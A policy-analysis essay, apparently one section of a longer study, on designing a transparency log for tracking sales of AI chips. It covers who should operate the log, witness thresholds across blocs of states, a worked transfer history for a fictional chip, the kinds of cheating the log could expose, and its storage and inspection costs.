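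The best protection against secret orders is to give operators little worth disclosing. Each country could keep the readable records of its own companies and send only cryptographic commitments to the common log. A secret order would then give a government mainly the records of companies it could already compel to answer. But a foreign official who wanted to read an entry would have to ask the country that held it, which could refuse or delay. Witnesses are a smaller risk because they don't need the entries. A government that seized a witness's computer would get hashes and a signing key, and could use the key to sign a false version of the log.

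*Chip states*, such as the US and Taiwan, can require their companies to report new chips, so they have the best information. But a government that runs a log can read it without an order. If the US held the readable entries, it could see which chips its rivals had bought, and it could leave out its own military's chips.

*Buyer states* would gain access to records they lack, such as the list of importers Malaysia requested. They would be well placed to check entries against the goods in their ports. Some might protect local resellers who brought in business, and a small country could come under pressure from its own officials and from abroad. For example, a chip state could threaten to withhold its next shipment unless the country handed over its log entries.

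*Vendors* have the original sales records, but Nvidia would have to obey American orders, and AMD or Huawei would not want to send their sales figures to a competitor. On the web, DigiCert and Sectigo put their own certificates in their own logs, and Chrome requires a second operator to promise to log them too. A chip registry could likewise let Nvidia log its own sales if an operator in another group of states also logged them.

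*An international agency* would have the strongest legal defence against a secret order. The treaties that create such bodies usually protect their staff from the host country's courts and forbid that country to search their archives. Member states could still influence the agency through its budget and appointments, or plant spies on its staff. They would also have to negotiate its powers before it could start work, which could take years.

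*Universities and non-profits* have no chips to sell. Let's Encrypt, run by a non-profit, accepts log submissions from every publicly trusted certificate authority, including its competitors. But these organisations have to obey local courts, and a small one may not be able to afford a long legal fight. They may also not last long enough. Valsorda advises new log operators to plan for at least three years, which is enough on the web because each log covers only certificates that expire within a set period. A chip can stay in use for more than three years, and investigators may need the record of its first sale after it has been scrapped.

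Universities and non-profits would therefore be better as witnesses than as record-keepers. A witness that closed could be replaced without moving any records, as long as enough others remained.

### Why three blocs are not enough

Governments that usually act together would probably supply witnesses as a group. Suppose three blocs, led by the US, by China and by the main buyer states, each supply three of the nine witnesses. They want no single bloc to be able to stop the log or help a dishonest operator maintain a split view.

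If the log requires seven signatures, any bloc can halt it by refusing to sign, because only six witnesses remain. Requiring six keeps the log running but lets any one dishonest bloc support a split view. For example, the operator could show the American bloc a version in which chip K-003 moves to Cedar Systems, and show the buyers' bloc a version without the transfer. If the Chinese bloc signed both, each version would have six signatures.

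| Blocs of three witnesses | Signatures required | Can one bloc halt the log? | Can one bloc support a split view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | No | No |
| 4 | 9 | No | No |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | No |

More witnesses per bloc would not help. Let b be the number of blocs, w the number of witnesses in each, and t the number of signatures required. To keep running without one bloc, the log needs

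t ≤ (b − 1)w.

A split view takes at least 2t − n dishonest witnesses, and here n is bw. To put this beyond the reach of one bloc, 2t − bw must be greater than w, so

t > (b + 1)w/2.

Both conditions can hold only if b − 1 is greater than (b + 1)/2, so b must be greater than 3. With three blocs of 100 witnesses each, t would have to be at most 200 and also more than 200.

With four blocs of three witnesses each, the members could require eight or nine signatures. If they required eight, the log could keep running when one bloc refused to sign and one other witness broke down, but a dishonest bloc would need to corrupt only one outside witness to support a split view. Requiring nine would raise that number to three, but a single breakdown during a bloc's boycott would stop the log.

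The fourth bloc might consist of international bodies, universities and non-profits, but it would have to be independent in practice. If China believed that most of these organisations depended on American money, it would count them and the US bloc as one group with six witnesses. With a threshold of eight, six witnesses could halt the log, and four would be enough to support a split view. By the same reasoning, protecting against any two blocs acting together requires at least seven blocs.

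A registry with exactly four blocs would also struggle to punish one of them. If it expelled a bloc, or if one walked out as Russia did, the remaining three would face the original dilemma. The dishonest bloc would know this, just as web operators know that Google can't easily suspend most of them. If the registry started with five blocs, it could lose one and still have four. The members could require ten of 15 signatures at first and eight of 12 afterwards, but they would need to agree on the change in advance, because the departing bloc might dispute it.

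Witnesses can't make an unwilling operator accept entries, so the registry would also need a successor ready to take over. Each bloc could hold an encrypted copy of the whole log, and the agreement could specify when the next operator would start and from which tree head.

### Who holds the registry in existing proposals

Most of the registry proposals described earlier would have a single custodian, either a national agency such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an international body. None includes a voting rule like the one above, although an international body could adopt one.

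A national registry would be the quickest to set up, because one government can write the rules and already has enforcement staff. It would work better for export control than for verifying a treaty, because China would have little reason to accept an American agency's count as evidence that the US was complying.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest another way to share custody. Rival states would together verify a data centre and use it for computations that keep the inputs private. The proposal is meant for checking how countries develop and use AI, but the data centre could also hold the readable entries of a chip registry. An official could ask how many processors a group of related companies had bought and receive only the total. If the machines released only approved answers, the host government would have to break into equipment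 that the other states were watching, because it could not get the records by sending the operator a secret order.

This would take much more work than a log with outside witnesses. States would have to inspect the hardware and software, and agree on which questions officials could ask. Officials could work out individual purchases by asking many narrow questions, so the rules would have to limit that too.

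Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because the institutions that run them tend to give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the resources. One of their examples is the European Coal and Steel Community, which governed industries central to its members' security and prosperity. A chip registry would be harder in one respect, because its purpose is to reveal how many chips each state has, whereas a state can give steel or money to a joint project without revealing how much it has left.

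### Refusal and private records

That disclosure is the main reason a powerful state might refuse to join. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A list of chips by site would show a rival which buildings matter most to a country's military, intelligence agencies and AI companies. Changes in the list could reveal a new project months before it produced anything.

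The US might also decide it had little to gain. It already receives reports from exporters and can threaten to withhold American technology. Joining an international registry would mean revealing its own chips to China and letting foreign witnesses sign or refuse its records. It might accept that in return for a reliable count of China's chips, but it would be harder to persuade if it thought its intelligence agencies could already estimate the number.

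China would have to decide whether to register smuggled chips. Registering them would give American investigators identifiers that they could trace back to the first buyers, and the smugglers' suppliers could lose their access to chips. Leaving them out would make China's declaration false from the start. An amnesty for chips acquired before a certain date could solve this, but the US would have to give up using those entries in prosecutions, and smugglers would have a reason to bring in more chips before the date. China might also object to reporting domestic production, since the figures would show how well its factories were coping with export controls.

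Governments could ask for an exemption for military chips. This would make it easier for them to join, but any company or ministry that wanted to hide processors could then try to have them classed as military. The agreement could limit this by capping the number of exempt chips. Inspectors would still need a way to check that number without visiting the sites where the chips are kept.

A state could also join and keep a private second record. This might be harmless if the record is a copy of every entry, which the government can use to check the common log. But a state with 2.3 million chips could also list them all in a secret database and declare only two million. Every proof for the declared chips would verify, and the log would contain no evidence of the other 300,000. Inspectors might learn of them from factory totals or from a defector who copied the database. With the copied identifiers,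 they could ask the registry for proofs that the undeclared chips had never been registered, and then try to find them.

The agreement could ask each state to seal its private record. On joining, a state would publish one top value for its complete list, including military sites, much as Cankaya proposes for TSMC's archive. It could open the list section by section as the members came to trust each other, but it could not rewrite an entry to match what foreign spies had found in the meantime. A state could still leave a site off the list, but if inspectors later found chips there, it could not claim to have listed them from the start.

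If the US and China would not share a registry, each could run its own log and witness the other's. Each could then check whether the other had only added entries, and not changed or deleted any, without seeing the entries themselves. They could also compare the two logs for legal exports, which should appear as a sale in one and a purchase in the other. A smuggled chip would probably be missing from the Chinese log and still be listed under its last declared holder in the American one.

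## A chip transfer log worked through, and the cheats it would expose

Nobody appears to run a transfer log for AI chips, so the following design is hypothetical. It takes inclusion proofs and witnesses from the web, and parts of its handover procedure from two blockchain schemes for tracking ordinary chips. Valapu, Saha and colleagues designed the first for processors assembled from several smaller dies (*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance*, 2024). They tested it on a million simulated transactions and knew of no real data to use. *ICtoken* (Balla, Zhao and Koushanfar, 2024) presents the second, a proof of concept that follows a chip into a circuit board and then into a finished device.

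### From the factory to the scrapyard

Chip K-011 passes through five fictional companies. Elm Chips designs and sells it, and Fir Servers builds it into a server. Alder Cloud buys the server for its site in Oslo, and Birch Labs later buys it second-hand for use in Singapore. Hazel Recycling finally destroys the chip.

Two operators from different blocs each run a log, and every entry goes into both. An entry shows a coded number for the chip, like the indexes in key transparency, and hides the companies, sites and signatures behind a cryptographic commitment. Registry offices in the countries involved hold the readable text and check the signatures. An entry takes effect only when each log can supply an inclusion proof against a tree head that enough witnesses have signed.

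On the web, a certificate authority can choose among many logs because one certificate doesn't depend on another, but each sale of a chip depends on the one before it. If Elm could choose its logs, it could sell K-011 to Fir in one pair of logs and to another buyer in a different pair, and both buyers would get valid proofs. When everyone uses the same two logs, each operator can refuse a second sale of a chip while the first is pending. If the two logs receive conflicting sales in different orders, neither sale takes effect and Elm has to withdraw one.

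A sale takes two entries, an offer from the seller and an acceptance from the buyer.

| Step | What the entry records | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, May 2027 | K-011's fused identifier and public key | The factory and Elm Chips | Inspectors who count chips at the factory |
| First sale, May 2027 | New holder: Fir Servers | Elm Chips, then Fir Servers | Fir Servers, by reading the chip |
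| Assembly, June 2027 | K-011 is one of eight chips in server S-40 | Fir Servers | Alder Cloud, on delivery |
| Second sale, July 2027 | New holder and site: Alder Cloud, Oslo | Fir Servers, then Alder Cloud | Export officials, and later inspectors in Oslo |
| Resale, March 2031 | New holder and site: Birch Labs, Singapore | Alder Cloud, then Birch Labs | Officials in both countries |
| Handover for scrap, August 2033 | New holder: Hazel Recycling | Birch Labs, then Hazel Recycling | Hazel Recycling, by reading the chip |
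| Destruction, August 2033 | K-011 no longer exists | Hazel Recycling and an inspector | The inspector, before the chip goes into the crusher |

Only a manufacturer can register a chip in Valapu and colleagues' scheme, so a reseller can't register one that doesn't exist. The scheme stores a hash of the identifier instead of the identifier itself, and a log for AI chips would add a secret random number, as with TSMC's archive. Because both the factory and Elm sign, inspectors have two parties to question if fewer chips are registered than left the production line.

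Elm signs its offer on 20 May, but K-011 remains in Elm's name while it travels. When the chip arrives on 24 May, Fir reads its identifier through the test pins, compares it with the entry and signs the acceptance. Valapu and colleagues delay the change of ownership until the recipient accepts to deal with theft in transit. If the truck disappeared on 22 May, Elm would still be the recorded holder and would have to explain the loss.

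Balla and colleagues' system checks only the previous owner's signature, and the new owner just needs an account. In a chip registry, a company expecting an inspection could then assign 200 missing servers to Alder Cloud without its consent, so the design here also requires the buyer's signature.

The assembly step could use a method from Balla and colleagues, who combine the identifiers of all the chips on a board into one Merkle hash. This hash becomes the board's identifier, and the boards' identifiers are combined in turn into one for the whole device. The identifier of server S-40 would then depend on all eight of its processors. An auditor who read the eight dies could recompute it, and a single substituted chip would give a different result.

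But their published procedures let an owner set these identifiers only once, and data centres replace parts all the time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* reports that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about 17,000 failures a year. The log would need an entry whenever a technician moved a processor to another server. A processor sent back to Elm for repair would need Elm's acceptance, so that owners could not explain a missing chip by claiming it was being repaired.

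Before Birch Labs pays for S-40 in 2031, it asks for proof that the latest entry for each chip names Alder Cloud. It can also check the chips' identifiers against a list of stolen chips. Cankaya cites the engineering association IEEE-USA, which compares chip identifiers to the serial numbers on banknotes because they allow this check. Officials would have to investigate theft reports, since a holder who had secretly sold some chips could report them stolen.

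In Balla and colleagues' scheme, a holder could not pass a chip flagged as defective to a recycler. They list recyclers among the possible owners, but their last recorded stage is the end user, and their transfer procedure rejects flagged chips. A registry needs a transfer for scrap and a final entry for destruction, or its total would keep growing as chips wore out. Some broken chips will not return an identifier when the inspector connects to the test pins. The inspector would then have to rely on the markings on the package, which a cheat could have copied from a working chip.

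### How the roles compare

| On the web | In the chip log | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate authority issues certificates and submits them | Chip makers, sellers and buyers sign entries and submit them | Partly, because many more parties submit entries and some profit from lying |
| A domain owner looks for certificates it did not order | The recorded holder looks for transfers it did not sign | Well for a false transfer, badly for a diversion |
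| A browser refuses unlogged certificates | Licensing offices, vendors, insurers or customers might refuse unlogged chips | Badly |
| A log operator adds entries and signs tree heads | A log operator does the same | Well |
| A monitor reads every entry | Officials and inspectors read the entries they have access to | Partly, because the public cannot read them |

The weakness in the first row is easy to underestimate. Treitz and Künnemann note that there are hundreds of root certificate authorities and that each is audited yearly. Chip resellers face no such audit, and a smuggler can set up a new reseller in a few weeks.

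### Who would complain about a diversion

A false certificate for alder.example endangers Alder Cloud's customers and reputation, so Alder wants to find it. But suppose Birch Labs accepts S-40 and secretly ships it to a buyer in a country under export controls. Elm, Fir and Alder have already been paid, and neither Birch nor the new owner has any reason to complain. The shipment harms the governments that made the export rule, but they don't own the chips and receive no alert.

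Under Shavit's rule, the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, which would give somebody a reason to complain. Belfield supports such a rule because it would encourage each company in the chain to look out for diversion. It would also make honest sellers insist on logging. Alder is liable for S-40 until Birch signs its acceptance, so Alder will press Birch to sign. But the rule fails if the last holder is a shell company with no assets.

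The registry could require a deposit from new buyers, but it would have to be very large. In the Taiwanese case, the alleged profit was about $287,000 per server. If inspectors caught half of all diversions, the deposit would have to exceed $574,000 per server to make smuggling unprofitable. That is more than the price of the server, roughly $500,000, and honest start-ups might not be able to raise it.

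Rewarding informants may be cheaper. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would apply the same model to chip export violations. On those terms, a warehouse worker whose report led to a $100 million penalty would receive at least $10 million. The paper warns that such a programme can't easily reach insiders who work for a foreign state.

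Valapu and colleagues propose a different incentive in which each company has a reputation score. When the final buyer confirms that a chip works, every seller in the chip's history gains points equal to the price it charged. When an authority confirms that a chip is defective, the sellers' scores fall by a fraction. The scores could help against counterfeits, but they would reward smuggling, because smuggled chips work. For example, if Company-1 had confirmed that its $2.5 billion worth of servers worked, Supermicro would have earned 2.5 billion points.

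An authority could treat diversion as a defect, but it would have to reverse the penalties. The scheme punishes the manufacturer most and can punish later sellers less, which makes sense for a factory fault. In a diversion, the company that dealt with the smuggler usually deserves more blame than the manufacturer. Companies could also raise their scores by trading the same chips among themselves, a problem that Valapu and colleagues leave to future work.

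### Who could refuse an unlogged chip

Export licences are the most direct substitute for the browser's refusal. An official could reject a company's next order if any chip from its last one lacked an acceptance or had failed an inspection. Belfield argues that buyers can't escape this pressure by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is soon out of date. But the official would check the log only when somebody applied for a licence. A front company whose entries were all in order would pass, and the threat of losing the next order wouldn't deter a company that planned to buy once and disappear. A licensing office also wouldn't see sales within a single country, and it couldn't put pressure on buyers who could get their chips from a domestic maker.

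A vendor sees its customers more often. Elm could check the log before repairing a chip or supplying new software for it. At Meta's failure rate, a smuggler's customer with 10,000 chips would have about 1,700 hardware failures a year and no help from the manufacturer. Not all of these failures would disable a chip, and the customer could take spare parts from other smuggled servers. Software is harder to withhold, since one registered customer can download an update and pass it on. Elm could prevent this by encrypting each update for a single chip, if the hardware supported it, but a clerical error in the log could then deprive an honest owner of a security fix. Elm would also have to enforce a rule that cost it sales.

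Insurers and lenders have money at stake. An insurer could refuse to cover servers against fire or theft without an inclusion proof for every chip inside. A bank that accepted servers as security for a loan would want to know that the borrower still owned them. Both might send their own inspectors, who would have a stronger reason than a friendly auditor to read the dies. But smugglers can go without insurance and pay in cash instead of borrowing, and the largest cloud companies can afford to cover their own losses. An insurer also loses nothing on a diverted server unless somebody makes a claim, which a smuggler would avoid.

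Large customers could refuse to buy or rent unlogged chips. Only a few would have to agree at first. Belfield suggests that a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If the big cloud companies bought only logged chips, unlogged ones would lose value on the ordinary second-hand market, but not in China, where smuggled servers have sold for about twice the American price. A customer who rents processors over the internet can't see which chip it is using, so it would need the chip to sign a challenge with its registered key.

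The closest equivalent to the browser is a chip that won't run without a valid licence. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes proposals for offline licensing, in which a chip's owner must renew its licence periodically. A registry could grant renewals only to chips whose latest entry was valid. If licences lasted 90 days, a smuggled chip would stop working within that time unless its new owner could bypass the licence check.

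Existing chips lack this feature, and manufacturers can't add it later unless the chip already has suitable firmware, so millions of chips would remain outside the system for years. The licence would also be the kind of kill switch that Nvidia opposes. Whoever issued renewals could shut down another country's data centres in a dispute, so rival states would probably refuse to buy such chips or demand a share of the control. A mistake would also do more harm than it does on the web. Chrome stops enforcing its logging rule when its list of logs is too old, so that websites keep working. If a chip did the same, its owner could easily cheat by disconnecting it from the network.

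Licences, repairs, insurance and purchasing rules could work together, because a large data centre needs most of them over several years. They would put more pressure on a company that wants to stay in business than on a state prepared to do without them.

### Ten cheats

| Cheat | What would reveal it | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of an old entry | The log alone | Somebody outside has kept an earlier tree head |
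| Backdating of an entry | The log alone | Tree heads from the claimed date survive |
| Split view | The log alone | Enough witnesses are honest |
| Omission by an operator | The log alone | The buyer or seller wants the entry and asks for a proof |
| False entry | The log with inspection | Inspectors test the claim as well as the signature |
| Unreported resale | The log with inspection | A missing chip is in the sample, or customs officers find it |
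| Unregistered production | The log with inspection | Inspectors know about the factory and can count its output |
| Swapped identity | The log with inspection | Inspectors read the silicon and rule out a relay |
| Colluding operators and witnesses | The log with inspection | Inspectors from different blocs compare tree heads |
| Rental to a barred user | Neither | Investigators need the cloud company's customer records |

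By itself, the log deals with cheating by whoever keeps the records. The US and Taiwanese prosecutors mostly allege cheating by buyers and sellers, which falls in the middle of the table. An inspector can expose this cheating without a log, but the log provides a list that nobody has altered since the last visit.

A log can show when an entry was added, but it can't verify the sale date written in it. If Birch Labs and Cedar Systems complete a chip sale in March but sign the entry in May, the log will date the entry to May, but they can still claim any sale date. A registry could discourage such backdating by requiring both signatures within a few days of delivery and treating late entries as a reason to inspect.

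To hide a sale in this design, the operators would have to recruit enough witnesses to sign two versions of the log. Suppose they show American officials a version that places K-011 in Oslo, and Singaporean officials one that places it in Singapore. An American inspector who finds the chip in Singapore will ask for its latest entry, and the host will produce a proof that doesn't match the tree head the inspector brought from home. The two signed tree heads are then evidence against everyone who signed both. The operators could avoid detection for a while by hiding only chips that no foreign inspector was likely to visit.

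The log sometimes exposes a copied identifier without an inspection. If a cheat copies K-011's identifier onto another chip and tries to register that chip, the log will already contain the identifier. But if the cheat puts the copy in a warehouse and sends the real chip abroad, no entry is added, so an inspector has to test the copy to detect the swap.

How many chips inspectors must test to catch unreported resales depends largely on the smallest number worth hiding. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that a developer could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in up to two years with 544 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, divided among 34 sites connected by ordinary broadband. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond the largest public run of this kind, so the true number could be considerably higher or lower. If the estimate is about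 right, inspectors would have to test about 55,000 chips in a registry of ten million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 544 missing. If 5,000 were missing, about 6,000 tests would give the same chance.

If Alder Cloud rents S-40 to a company that fronts for a barred user, every entry for the server remains true, so neither the log nor an inspection would reveal the rental. Belfield proposes that governments collect reports from cloud companies about very large computing jobs. A registry could put those reports in an append-only log too, so that a cloud company could not later change a customer's name. The customer could still be a front, and the barred user could divide its work among several cloud companies to stay below the reporting threshold.

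### Chip shipments and certificate volumes

The logs would have plenty of room. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 add up to about 9.0 million AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The estimates leave out much of the fourth quarter, and if it matched the third, the year's total would be about 10.4 million. Both totals are approximate because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about a factor of two. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon, which account for 2.0 million of the 9.0 million chips.

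By late 2025 the certificate authority Let's Encrypt was often issuing ten million certificates a day (Let's Encrypt, 2025), about as many as the chips the five chip companies shipped in a year. Cloudflare reports that a single log, Nimbus2026, grew by 610,214 entries an hour over one week, or about 14.6 million a day.

| | Number | Time to log at Nimbus2026's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 10.4 million | 17 hours |
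| All their entries, at 11 per chip | 114 million | 8 days |
| The same, if yearly shipments were 27 times larger | 3.1 billion | 7 months |

The 11 entries are K-011's history without repairs. The last row assumes shipments triple every year for three years. Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year, but part of that growth comes from faster chips, so the number of chips should rise more slowly.

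Storage would not be a constraint either. Balla and colleagues' record takes 714 bytes, and a second signature of the same type would bring it to about 970 bytes. At that size, 114 million entries would fill about 110 gigabytes.

Some chips would produce fewer entries, which is not always a good sign. About a quarter of the chips in the 2025 count were Google's own design, and Google was their only direct customer until 2026. After Google accepted them, no outside buyer would sign for them, so from then on the log would contain only Google's own account of where they were.

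Inspections would cost far more than the logs. At Shavit's figure of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, checking every chip shipped in 2025 just once would take about 10,400 inspectors, 37 times as many as the IAEA had in 2021.
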